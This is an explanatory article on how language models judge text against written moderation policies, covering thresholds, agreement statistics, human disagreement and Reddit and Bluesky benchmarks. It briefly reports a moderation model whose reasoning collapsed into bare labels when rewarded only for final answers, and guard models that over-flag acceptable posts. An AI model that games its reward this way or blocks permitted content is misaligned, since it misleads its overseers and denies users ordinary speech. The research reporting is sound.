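# How reliably language models judge whether text violates a given policy

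## What it means for a model to judge text against a policy

Organisations that handle a lot of text usually have written rules about what it may contain. A social network has community standards, a company with a chatbot has a list of subjects the chatbot must avoid, and an AI laboratory may have a document describing how its models should behave. For most of the internet's history, people applied these rules with help from software that recognised a few kinds of bad content. Many organisations now give the rules and the text to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask whether the text breaks the rules. A model in this role is a *policy judge*, and its answer is a *verdict*.

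Suppose a forum for people with asthma has this rule:

> Members may not offer prescription medicines to one another. Members may say where a pharmacy has a medicine in stock.

Someone then posts:

> Mill Street pharmacy has the blue inhalers again. I picked up three, so message me if you can't get there before the weekend.

The exception covers the opening sentence. The rest could be an offer to hand over an inhaler, which the rule forbids, or to run an errand, which the rule does not mention. Careful moderators could disagree about it, and even a model that reads well has to guess what the forum's owners would want.

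### From policy and text to a verdict

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, Meta, 2025) treats the task as classification. The prompt combines an instruction, the policy P and the text C, and the model returns reasoning, a label, and a probability p that C violates P. The operator picks a threshold t between 0 and 1, and the system flags the text when p is at least t. If the model gives the inhaler post a probability of 0.6, a forum with a threshold of 0.5 removes it, while one with a threshold of 0.8 leaves it up.

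The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose removing an acceptable post does harm a, leaving up a violating one does harm b, and a post violates the policy with probability p. Flagging the post then has an expected harm of (1 − p)a, and leaving it alone has an expected harm of pb, so flagging is better when p ≥ a/(a + b). A forum that thinks a missed medicine offer is four times as bad as a wrongful removal should flag posts when p is at least 0.2. Liu and colleagues tune the threshold on a validation set (labelled texts kept out of training) until the errors, or the harm from them, meet a target. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system for screening chatbot traffic in which the operator can set a different threshold for every request.

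All of this assumes that the judge returns an informative p. If it returns only a label, its operator has no threshold to adjust. Even when it returns p, p may carry less information than it seems to. Liu and colleagues found that when a model reasons in writing before it answers, its probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, because the reasoning has often stated the conclusion before the model writes the label. One of their remedies is to sample several lines of reasoning about the same text and combine the results.

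### What a wrong verdict costs

Platforms use the verdict to decide whether a post or an account stays up. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors and catch 10% more violations than human reviewers.

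A missed violation leaves a scam or a threat in front of users, while a wrongful flag silences someone. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a day of action. Meta blamed its automated network-security systems, so the case shows the harm a wrong automated decision can do, but it isn't evidence about language models reading policies. Appeals are supposed to catch such mistakes. Meta (2026) said in March that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts, but in July Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban was often through more AI.

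Developers also use judges as *guardrails*, which screen users' messages to an AI system or the system's replies. According to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), blocking too much gives users a poor experience, while blocking too little leaves gaps in safety. If the asthma forum ran a chatbot, over-blocking would mean refusing an ordinary question about doses. Guardrails also need to be fast because the user is often waiting. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the company uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a slower reasoning judge, but that safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches.

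Third, laboratories use judges' verdicts as training feedback, making them part of the reward that shapes another model. A single wrong verdict hardly matters here, but a consistent error is worse than it would be on a platform. The trained model may repeat the error in all its later answers, with no removed post for anyone to appeal or restore.

Even when every label is correct, a reward that checks only the label can fail to teach a model to reason. Liu and colleagues wanted their moderation model to reason, but rewarded it only for matching the correct final label. During training, its explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and by the end the model was simply asserting true or false without giving reasons.

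### Fixed categories and written policies

Early automation used keyword filters and hash matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known bad files), and later trained classifiers. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that such methods remain sensitive to changes in wording and to ambiguous context. A filter for the word "inhaler" would catch the Mill Street post along with every harmless forum question that contains the word.

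Classifiers do better than keywords, but most are *fixed-category guards*, which detect a set list of harms regardless of the user's policy. For instance, OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) announced an endpoint that checks for content such as sexual, hateful or violent text. To train such a classifier, people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers a boundary from them without being given the policy itself. When the policy changes, someone has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier, which is slow. Liu and colleagues describe how, at Meta, policy staff label a few hundred examples, then expert reviewers need about two months of training before they produce a few hundred labels a week.

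A *policy-reading judge* takes the policy as part of its input, so an operator can change the rules by editing a document. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a model judge text against written principles and used those judgments as training feedback. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) described using a model to judge content against platform rules. Policy experts labelled a small set of examples, GPT-4 labelled the same set from the written policy without seeing their labels, and the experts used the disagreements to find and fix unclear passages in the policy. OpenAI said this cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours.

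Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, falls between the two kinds. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained the model on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses covering six categories of harm, and kept the rest for testing. But the prompt also lists the categories, and a user can replace them. To make the model use this list, the researchers sometimes deleted the violated category from a training prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe".

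That may not be enough to make a model follow an unfamiliar policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran a Llama Guard model on random posts from the social network Bluesky. It scored far below the general-purpose model it was built on, and adding Bluesky's full policy to the prompt did not close the gap. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) counts the Llama Guard family among models whose developers train and test them on a single list of harms. Llama Guard's list had six categories at first and later thirteen.

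Open models designed for arbitrary policies arrived in 2025. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced one family in September, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduced a family built to check the actions of AI agents, with training data that includes policies of up to 100 rules.

For the asthma forum, the closest category in the original Llama Guard list covers illegal dealings in regulated substances such as drugs, tobacco and alcohol. That category fits a spare inhaler badly and doesn't include the pharmacy exception. Another forum might allow members to pass on unopened medicines and want the opposite verdict on the same words. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which also needs more time and computing. An operator with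 a stable rule and plenty of labelled examples may be better off with a classifier.

Some judges report only whether text violates the policy, while others also list the rules it breaks. *LPG* (2026) defines a guardrail's output as a safe-or-unsafe verdict plus the set of violated policy items. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that lets operators turn the list of violated categories on or off.

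Scoring depends on whether the judge must identify the broken rule. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, number the rules from 1 to m and let 0 stand for "no rules broken". A yes/no test checks only whether the judge is right about the answer being 0, while an exact test requires the right number. Suppose the forum also bans advertising, its owners decide that the inhaler post is a forbidden offer of medicine, and the judge flags it as an advertisement. The judge passes the yes/no test but fails the exact one, and the member who appeals gets the wrong explanation. Because each answer is a single number, Mazzoni and Failla had to leave out 175 sentences that each broke several parts of Facebook's hate-speech policy. OpenAI's internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard is even stricter, supplying several policies together and counting an answer as correct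 only if the verdict is right under every one.

### Measuring a judge on 100 posts

To score a judge, someone has to decide what the right answers are. These are the *reference labels*, and they usually come from people. Say the forum's moderators label 100 posts and the judge then labels the same posts:

| | Moderators: violates | Moderators: does not violate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: violates** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
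| **Judge: does not violate** | 3 | 94 | 97 |
| **Total** | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these four inner cells.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all texts that really violate | 4/100 = 4% |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that really violate | 1/3 = 33% |
| Recall | Share of violating texts that the judge flags | 1/4 = 25% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.29 |
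| False positive rate | Share of acceptable texts that the judge flags | 2/96 = 2.1% |
| False negative rate | Share of violating texts that the judge misses | 3/4 = 75% |

The judge and the moderators agree on 95 posts out of 100, but they would agree on 96 if the judge never flagged anything.

*Kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. The version for two raters is Cohen's kappa, and Fleiss's kappa handles more. Here the judge flags 3% of posts and the moderators 4%. If both handed out their labels at random at those rates, they would agree on "violates" with probability 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.0012 and on "does not violate" with probability 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.9312, or 0.9324 in all. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most it could have been:

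(0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324) = 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, so 0.26 is poor. If the moderators had instead found 50 violations among the 100 posts, and the judge had again disagreed with them on five, chance agreement would fall to 0.5 and kappa would rise to 0.90.

Real raters produce the same effect. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs before breeding. They agreed on 53, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because almost every dog passed. When passes and fails were evened out, with the number of agreements kept at 53, kappa rose to 0.77. One scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* combines high agreement with a negative kappa.

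Kappas from collections with different prevalence are therefore hard to compare, and a low kappa is a reason to check the cells of the agreement table before blaming the raters. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement on each answer separately. In the dog example, agreement was 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no". For a judge, agreement on "violates" has the same formula as F1.

Precision also depends on prevalence. If half the texts in a test set violate the policy, a judge with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% will be right in about 95% of its flags. But when Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts, only 2.7% were unsafe. At that prevalence, the same judge would catch about 24 violations in every 1,000 posts and wrongly flag about 49 acceptable ones, so only about a third of its flags would be right. By contrast, Bluesky's own moderation system had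 a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 on those posts, meaning it flagged no acceptable posts but missed about 88% of the unsafe ones.

### What "reliable" can mean

The measures above compare a judge with people, and agreement with people is the most familiar sense of "reliable". Agreement shows reliability only if the reference labels are sound, and there may be no sound label for the inhaler post.

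Reliability can also mean that a judge gives the same verdict each time. Language models sometimes give different verdicts on an identical prompt, and the share of verdicts that differ between repeats is the *rerun noise*. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, estimate it by running each prompt three times and counting the pairs of verdicts that disagree. They then reword the policy without changing its meaning and count the *flips*, the verdicts that change. Subtracting the rerun noise leaves the flips caused by the rewording. If 4% of verdicts differ on a plain rerun and 10% differ after a paraphrase, the paraphrase accounts for six percentage points. Stability alone doesn't show that a judge's verdicts are correct, since a judge that never flags anything is perfectly stable.

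The remaining sense, that the judge gives its answer because of what the policy says, is harder to test. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) gives a toy example with three texts and two criteria. The model gives each text the same answer under both criteria. It gets two of the three texts right on each criterion, a plausible result, but gets both answers right for only one text. Scoring each criterion separately therefore doesn't reveal that the criterion made no difference to the model's answers.

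The forum could run a similar check by changing its rule to let members give away unopened inhalers. A judge that flagged the Mill Street post under the old rule should now pass it. If it flags the post again, it was probably reacting to the mention of inhalers and a private message rather than to the rule. Weng and colleagues require verdicts to stay the same when only the policy's wording changes and to move in the expected direction when its standard changes. They require both because a judge that ignored the policy altogether would easily pass the wording test. A forum that never edits its rules could use such a judge for years without noticing the problem.

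## How far people agree on what breaks a rule

A judge's score depends on the reference labels as well as on the judge. Suppose the asthma forum's owner rechecks the two posts in the sample of 100 that only the judge flagged, and decides that both break the rule. The judge's verdicts haven't changed, but its precision rises from 33% to 100%, its recall from 25% to 50% and its F1 from 0.29 to 0.67. An owner who rechecks only the disagreements will tend to overstate the judge's accuracy, because every label the owner changes will then match the judge's verdict.

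### Whose answer counts as right

Reference labels usually come from the last action a moderator took, a majority vote, an expert's ruling, or the policy author's reading.

Platforms already have records of past actions, so using them as labels takes little extra work, but the records include unnoticed mistakes and reflect unwritten customs. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) compares a model's decisions with those of human moderators on Reddit, where both researchers work. In a sample with extra contested cases, the model and the humans disagreed 6,760 times. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rated the first model's decision as supportable under the written rules in 80.6% of these disagreements. Sometimes the human had applied an unwritten norm, and sometimes the rules allowed either decision. This second model is small, and people checked its ratings on only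 30 cases, where their own ratings correlated with them at 0.66. Still, the result suggests that a model scored against past actions can be marked wrong for following the rules as written.

A majority vote removes one person's mistakes, but it counts a narrow majority the same as a unanimous one. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments for anti-immigrant hostility without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the majority on 96.3% of the comments where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% of the others. The number of voters also matters. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues found that the majority decision of three human reviewers differs measurably from a single reviewer's decision (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026).

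Experts can settle or discard cases that others find hard. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark of posts that combine images and text, had GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each judge every case twice. If any of the four answers differed, experts reviewed the case, and the researchers removed it if it was still ambiguous. A model probably scores higher on the remaining cases than it would on a platform, where it would also have to judge ambiguous posts. Pinterest keeps borderline posts and judges them by the written policy, so Dobi and colleagues count it as an error when its model flags something unpleasant that falls just short of a violation.

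The policy's author can also supply the labels. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues did roughly this in *CoPE* (2025) to train a small model that judges text against a policy for Zentropi, a company that sells such tools. They wrote a policy, had a language model reword it, and ran a GPT-4-based labelling tool under both versions. Where the two labels differed, the team kept whichever was more faithful to the original policy. They then revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. These labels reflect what the author meant, but only for policies that can be made this precise. They may also contain GPT-4's mistakes, since the team didn't review posts that the tool gave the same wrong label under both versions.

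On the team's own hate-speech test, CoPE had an F1 of 0.91 and Llama Guard 3 had 0.74. On Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset, the scores were 0.84 and 0.83. Someone choosing between the two models would see a large lead for CoPE on the first test and almost none on the second. The tests also used different texts and policies, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

For the asthma forum, the owner's reading of the rule seems the best standard for testing whether the judge applies it as intended. Past actions are a better standard if the owner wants the judge to act as the moderators have.

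### Disputed cases on Reddit

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on disagreement between working moderators. It uses five years of published moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, covering about 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 people and 67 bots. The researchers ended the dataset in late November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to avoid any effect it had on moderation. They count a case as disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same item.

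Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. In 87% of the disputed sequences a bot acted first and a human last, and nearly all of these began with a bot's removal that a human directly reversed. Many of the bots were simple keyword filters. One removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its list of banned strings included "tren". Most of the sequences therefore show people correcting crude software, and only 7.8% both began and ended with a human. (The paper also attributes 54% of the disputed activity to cases with no bot at all, which is hard to reconcile with the 87%.)

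Across 11,587 pairs in which one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. It could also mean that senior moderators' decisions stand whether or not they are right. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, while rules about format rarely caused disputes.

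The researchers then tested six language models on 24,000 of these cases, 1,000 from each community. Half were disputed, and half ended in removal. Each model saw the comment, the community's name and description, and its rules. The reference label was the last action in the log. The researchers scored the models by *macro-F1*, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for finding removals and for finding approvals. On a balanced set, always approving scores 0.33 and tossing a coin scores about 0.5.

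| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed among humans | Disputed, with a bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Even the best models did about as well as chance on cases where humans disagreed. More surprisingly, none scored above 0.61 on undisputed cases. This may be partly because the final action often had little to do with what the comment said. Among the comments with a recorded reason, almost 40% were in the log because moderators had put the whole thread under review.

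Alipour and colleagues also measured how much the text reveals about the outcome. They trained an older model, RoBERTa-large, to predict the final action from the comment alone, and calculated

log₂ p(actual action, given the text) − log₂ p(actual action, without the text).

A positive value means the text helped the prediction, and a negative one means it misled the model. One disputed comment begins "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and mentions buying during downtime at work. Moderators eventually removed it. Its value was −2.4, which means the model put the chance of removal at only about 9% after reading it, down from 50% before.

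Scores were generally lower for decisions that people disputed than for undisputed ones. The researchers conclude that disputed cases are intrinsically hard and that better models may not be enough. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because a comment that is baffling alone can obviously break the rules when read in its thread. The models were also small or are now old, and the communities were mostly political and controversial, and had all chosen to publish their logs. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what a current model could do with the whole conversation, but they are better evidence that a comment and a list of rules often don't contain enough information to predict what moderators will do.

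### Why reviewers disagree

Two moderators could disagree about the Mill Street post for several reasons. The rule doesn't define "offer", so one may think it covers running an errand and the other may not. They may not know whether the member has inhalers to hand over or is willing to collect someone's prescription. They may read the post the same way but disagree about whether applying the rule strictly matters more than helping a stranger. Or one of them may have skimmed it and missed the last sentence.

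A better policy helps most when disagreement comes from an undefined word. O'Herlihy and Català used a model to audit 37,286 moderation decisions from r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer community, under three versions of the same rules. Given only the rules' titles, the model judged that the opposite decision was also justifiable in 18.2% of cases. Adding short descriptions cut this to 8.8%, and using the full text, with exceptions and worked examples, cut it only slightly further, to 7.4%. The community's moderators had spent more than a decade refining these rules, so 7.4% may be close to as low as better wording can get it.

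A policy's wording can't supply facts that reviewers are missing. In the TikTok study, the expert declined to label some comments as being about immigrants because the connection depended on a video that wasn't shown, while language models inferred a connection anyway. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separated uncertainty due to missing context from uncertainty due to differing perspectives. On the most uncertain tenth of a set of online comments rated for toxicity, adding context reduced the first kind by 25.7%, and having raters deliberate reduced the second by 11.2%. A policy can at least tell reviewers what to do when they lack context, such as leaving the post up.

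Differences in values are harder to deal with. A precise rule can produce uniform verdicts without changing anyone's mind, because it replaces a question such as "is this offensive?" with one such as "does this call for violence against a listed group?" The disagreement then shifts to whoever writes the list. A second reader can catch mistakes caused by skimming, but rewriting the policy does almost nothing to prevent them.

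### Posts with more than one acceptable answer

Even careful reviewers with all the facts may find either verdict on a text reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that such texts have no single correct label, and that the usual way of collecting labels hides this. They call the problem *rating indeterminacy* in a later version of the paper.

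Two groups of ten moderators could each vote 5–5 on the inhaler post for different reasons. In one group, five are sure it breaks the rule and five are sure it doesn't. In the other, all ten think either answer is fine and pick one because the form requires it. Guerdan and colleagues would let each person give a *response set*, meaning every answer the person considers reasonable. Five people in the first group would then include "violates", compared with all ten in the second.

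The distinction affects which judge looks best. Suppose that when people find both answers reasonable for a post, they usually choose "no" but a judge usually chooses "yes". Yes/no scoring counts the judge's "yes" as wrong, although those people would have accepted it. Another judge could score higher by choosing "no" on these posts, even if it made more mistakes on clear ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that, across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

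Results like these depend partly on modelling. For a toxicity test in the first version, Guerdan and colleagues had only forced choices from the raters, so they had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In their simulations, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. They recommend adding a "maybe" option for when both answers are reasonable, which made one rating per item as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

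A platform must still decide, even when both answers are reasonable. The asthma forum has to leave the inhaler post up or take it down, and a member is waiting for the decision. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that frontline reviewers mostly aren't allowed to use discretion, and that platforms write their policies to leave as little room for it as possible.

A decision is still needed, but that doesn't make the chosen answer the only correct one. Guerdan and colleagues' method counts an item as a violation if at least a share τ of people would include "violates" in their response sets, and they describe τ as a policy choice. O'Herlihy and Català defend loose rules as a deliberate choice, since very specific ones can create loopholes. They propose automating enforcement only in communities where the rules support at least 90% of the model's decisions and no more than 15% of cases are ambiguous.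 About 79% of decisions in their data came from communities that qualified, and people would decide the rest.

A judge that gets the inhaler post "wrong" has made a less serious error than one that misses an open sale of steroids, so it seems sensible to report accuracy separately for posts where reviewers agree and posts where they split. If the forum has a rule for breaking ties, the policy given to the judge should include that rule before anyone scores the judge on the split posts.

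### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

People often assume that a model can't agree with human raters more than they agree with one another. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, show that it can. Suppose every post has a right answer, each moderator finds it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two moderators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The majority of three is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. A judge that is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes of its own, then does better than a moderator on both comparisons:

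| | Agrees with one other moderator | Agrees with the majority of three other moderators |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator, right 80% of the time | 68% | 74% |
| Judge, right 90% of the time | 74% | 82% |
| Judge, always right | 80% | 90% |

Richie and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated two noisy annotators and trained a simple model on their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model always gave the more likely answer, while each annotator sometimes gave the other one. The model's advantage can disappear if the annotators use information it lacks, as Reddit's moderators probably did.

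The table's last row also shows a perfect judge scoring only 90%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues more generally that even pooled human labels can be wrong, and that a model's accuracy against them can be a lower bound on its real accuracy. But the bound depends on the model's mistakes being unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. If the judge and the majority make the same misreading, the score will be too high, and where people disagree over values, there may be no right answer to measure the judge against.

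A model judge may therefore agree with people more or less often than they agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in chatbot replies, two people labelled each of 90 replies. They agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76) and with the model judge 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), so on this rubric the judge agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other.

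The comparison came out worse for the models in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which looked for policy violations in 30 runs by AI agents. Two people agreed on 27 of the runs before discussing their differences. A committee of three recent models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, found only one of the five violations. It matched the people's final labels on 24 runs, one fewer than if it had flagged nothing.

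## Accuracy on real platform posts

Researchers often test judges on datasets in which violations are common, but nearly everything on a real platform is acceptable. In September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues published ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts that includes a random sample of ordinary traffic. Bluesky's posts and its moderation service's labels are public, so outsiders can score a model and the platform's own system on the same posts.

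### Four sets of Bluesky posts

The posts date from March to December 2025 and form four sets of 1,000.

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Share they judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Sampled from everything posted | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Sampled from posts that Bluesky had labelled, with its nine labels equally represented | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | The unlabelled posts most similar to those in the moderated set | 34.6% |
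| Safe | Sampled from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities | 0% |

"Unsafe" here means a post needs one of Bluesky's labels. Three labels cover rudeness, intolerance and threats, and the other six cover nudity, sexual material, gore and self-harm. A labeled post can sometimes stay up, since Bluesky allows consensual adult material that carries the right label. The posts include images, and most of the labels are largely about images, so the scores partly measure how well models interpret pictures.

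The researchers assigned the reference labels themselves, without professional moderators. Two of them labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions, without seeing its thread or following its links, and a third settled most of their disagreements. The first two had a kappa of 0.813 over the whole collection. Their kappa was probably well below that on the random posts, where they initially disagreed about 31 posts, more than the 27 finally judged unsafe.

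### What an F1 of 0.60 means

The team tested a dozen models. These are the results on random posts for two commercial models and the two best open ones, each with the full policy in its prompt:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

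Gemini's F1 is nearly three times Bluesky's, but part of the gap probably comes from where Bluesky sets its thresholds. Its system labels an image as pornography only if a commercial classifier scores it at least 0.90, and as self-harm only at 0.96 or above. Thresholds that high produce few wrong labels but many misses. Lowering them would catch more, but would also label more acceptable posts.

Gemini made few mistakes on acceptable posts, although its F1 was only 0.60. Its recall of 0.67 means it found 18 of the 27 violations in the random set. At a precision of 0.55, it also wrongly flagged about 15 of the 973 acceptable posts, a false positive rate of about 1.5%. Nearly half its flags were wrong because acceptable posts outnumbered violations by 36 to 1.

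If a test set had 500 violations and 500 acceptable posts, and Gemini's error rates stayed the same, it would find 335 violations and wrongly flag about eight acceptable posts. The larger share of violations alone would raise precision to 0.98 and F1 to about 0.80.

In practice the error rates would change too, because a test set with many violations usually contains acceptable posts that are harder to judge. The other ModerationBench sets show how large this effect can be. The last column below is calculated from Gemini's published precision and recall and the share of unsafe posts in each set.

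| Set | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | about 1.5% |
| Near-moderated | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 | about 12% |
| Moderated | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 | about 68% |

The moderated set gives the best F1 and the worst false positive rate. It contains only 163 acceptable posts, all of which Bluesky had labelled, and Gemini flagged about two thirds of them. All four models in the earlier table had an F1 of 0.92 on this set, but this is almost no evidence that they can tell acceptable posts from violating ones, because flagging every post would have scored 0.91.

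The random set is more informative, but it contains few violations. The 95% confidence interval for a recall of 18 out of 27 runs from about 0.48 to 0.81, so the ranking of the models could easily change with another sample. The count of 27 may also be wrong, because the paper gives the unsafe share of this set as 2.4% in one place and its recall figures fit 24 violations better. With 24, Gemini would have found 16 and wrongly flagged 13, which would barely change the rates.

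Whether these rates are good enough depends partly on volume. If the asthma forum received 200 posts a day and its judge did as well as Gemini did here, the judge would flag about seven posts a day, three of them wrongly, and a moderator could check them all. The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. At that volume, Gemini would wrongly flag around 55,000 posts a day. It would also cost close to $40,000 a day at the price the researchers paid, roughly a cent per post.

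### Definitions, reasons and detailed rules

Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of the policy the models received. The shortest prompt had only a definition of each label, 242 words in all. Other versions added either Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the reasons for its rules, or about 1,200 words of detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts. The longest version included all three.

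With definitions alone, models flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. The guidelines reduced flagging for most models. The detailed rules reduced it for every model and raised every model's F1 on random posts. Overall, the researchers report that adding detail roughly halved flagging rates and improved F1 by up to 25%. For example, the definition of "rude" alone leaves unclear whether swearing about a late train counts, but one of the added rules exempts crude language that expresses exasperation at a situation and doesn't attack anyone.

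The researchers had Claude Sonnet write most of these rules from the documentation of Hive, the commercial classifier behind Bluesky's automatic labels, and took some phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. Bluesky's moderators use different rules, which aren't public. The researchers had also written their own decision rules for labelling, covering cases such as artistic nudity, figurative threats and political criticism. The prompt's exemptions cover some of the same cases, so the models may have improved partly because the longer prompt was closer to the labellers' instructions. The result is still useful to someone who writes both the policy and the reference labels, as the forum's owner would.

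The extra text slowed an open model only a little. On posts with text and images, Gemma 4 processed 61 a minute with definitions alone and about 49 with the full policy. Labelling all 4,000 posts with GPT-5.6 cost $17 with definitions and $63 with the full policy. But Bluesky's policy has only about 3,000 words, compared with more than 26,000 for Meta's, so the experiment doesn't settle how well models handle the longest policies.

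### Past decisions as a guide

An operator can also show a model past decisions and leave out most of the rules. The researchers gave each model the label definitions, ten moderated posts per label, and ten safe posts. They chose the moderated posts at random, by how typical each was of its label, or by how similar each was to the post under review.

Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini scored 0.59 on random posts, about the same as with written rules. Gemma 4's recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31, which lowered its F1 from 0.52 to 0.47. A forum mostly concerned about missed violations might still prefer to use typical examples with Gemma 4.

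Similar examples did worst, although courts and moderators both look for the closest precedent. Averaged over ten models, the false positive rate was 28.7% with similar examples, 17.2% with random ones and 13.6% with typical ones. Wrong "rude" verdicts accounted for 43% of all the false positives. The choice of examples may explain these errors. Most of the ten were open models, and their prompts contained two to four times as many moderated posts as safe ones. The safe ones also came from organisations, whose posts rarely look like an argument between strangers. A model shown ten labelled insults that resemble the post it is judging, and no acceptable insults, has little evidence that the post is acceptable. Bluesky had also labelled many posts that the researchers considered acceptable, so some of the examples were probably mislabelled by the standard used for scoring.

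Using examples was also slower and more expensive, because most contain images. With typical examples, Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower than with the full written policy, and GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much. When prompts used examples, Google's interface also blocked up to 11.4% of requests for the moderated set before Gemini could answer, compared with at most 0.7% when they used written rules. An operator who relies on a commercial model needs a plan for blocked posts, which are often explicit.

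### Guard models on the same posts

On the random posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 with its own list of harms and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, compared with 0.44 for its general-purpose base model, Llama 4 Scout. With its own list, Llama Guard flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations, although the researchers considered all of those posts acceptable. With Bluesky's policy it flagged 4.5%, so the change of policy did affect its judgments. It still passed many insults that should have been labelled rude under that policy.

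Shieldstral, a small guard model from the French company Mistral, had an F1 of 0.13 on the random set, compared with 0.35 for Mistral's general-purpose model, even though its developers trained it to accept different policies. It found 96% of the violations but flagged 34% of all the posts. The comparison is a little unfair because Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and the general-purpose model has 24 billion. The researchers also asked Shieldstral ten questions about each post, one per harm, and flagged the post if any answer passed the default threshold of 0.5. A threshold tuned on Bluesky posts might have removed many of the wrong flags.

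### When two models disagree

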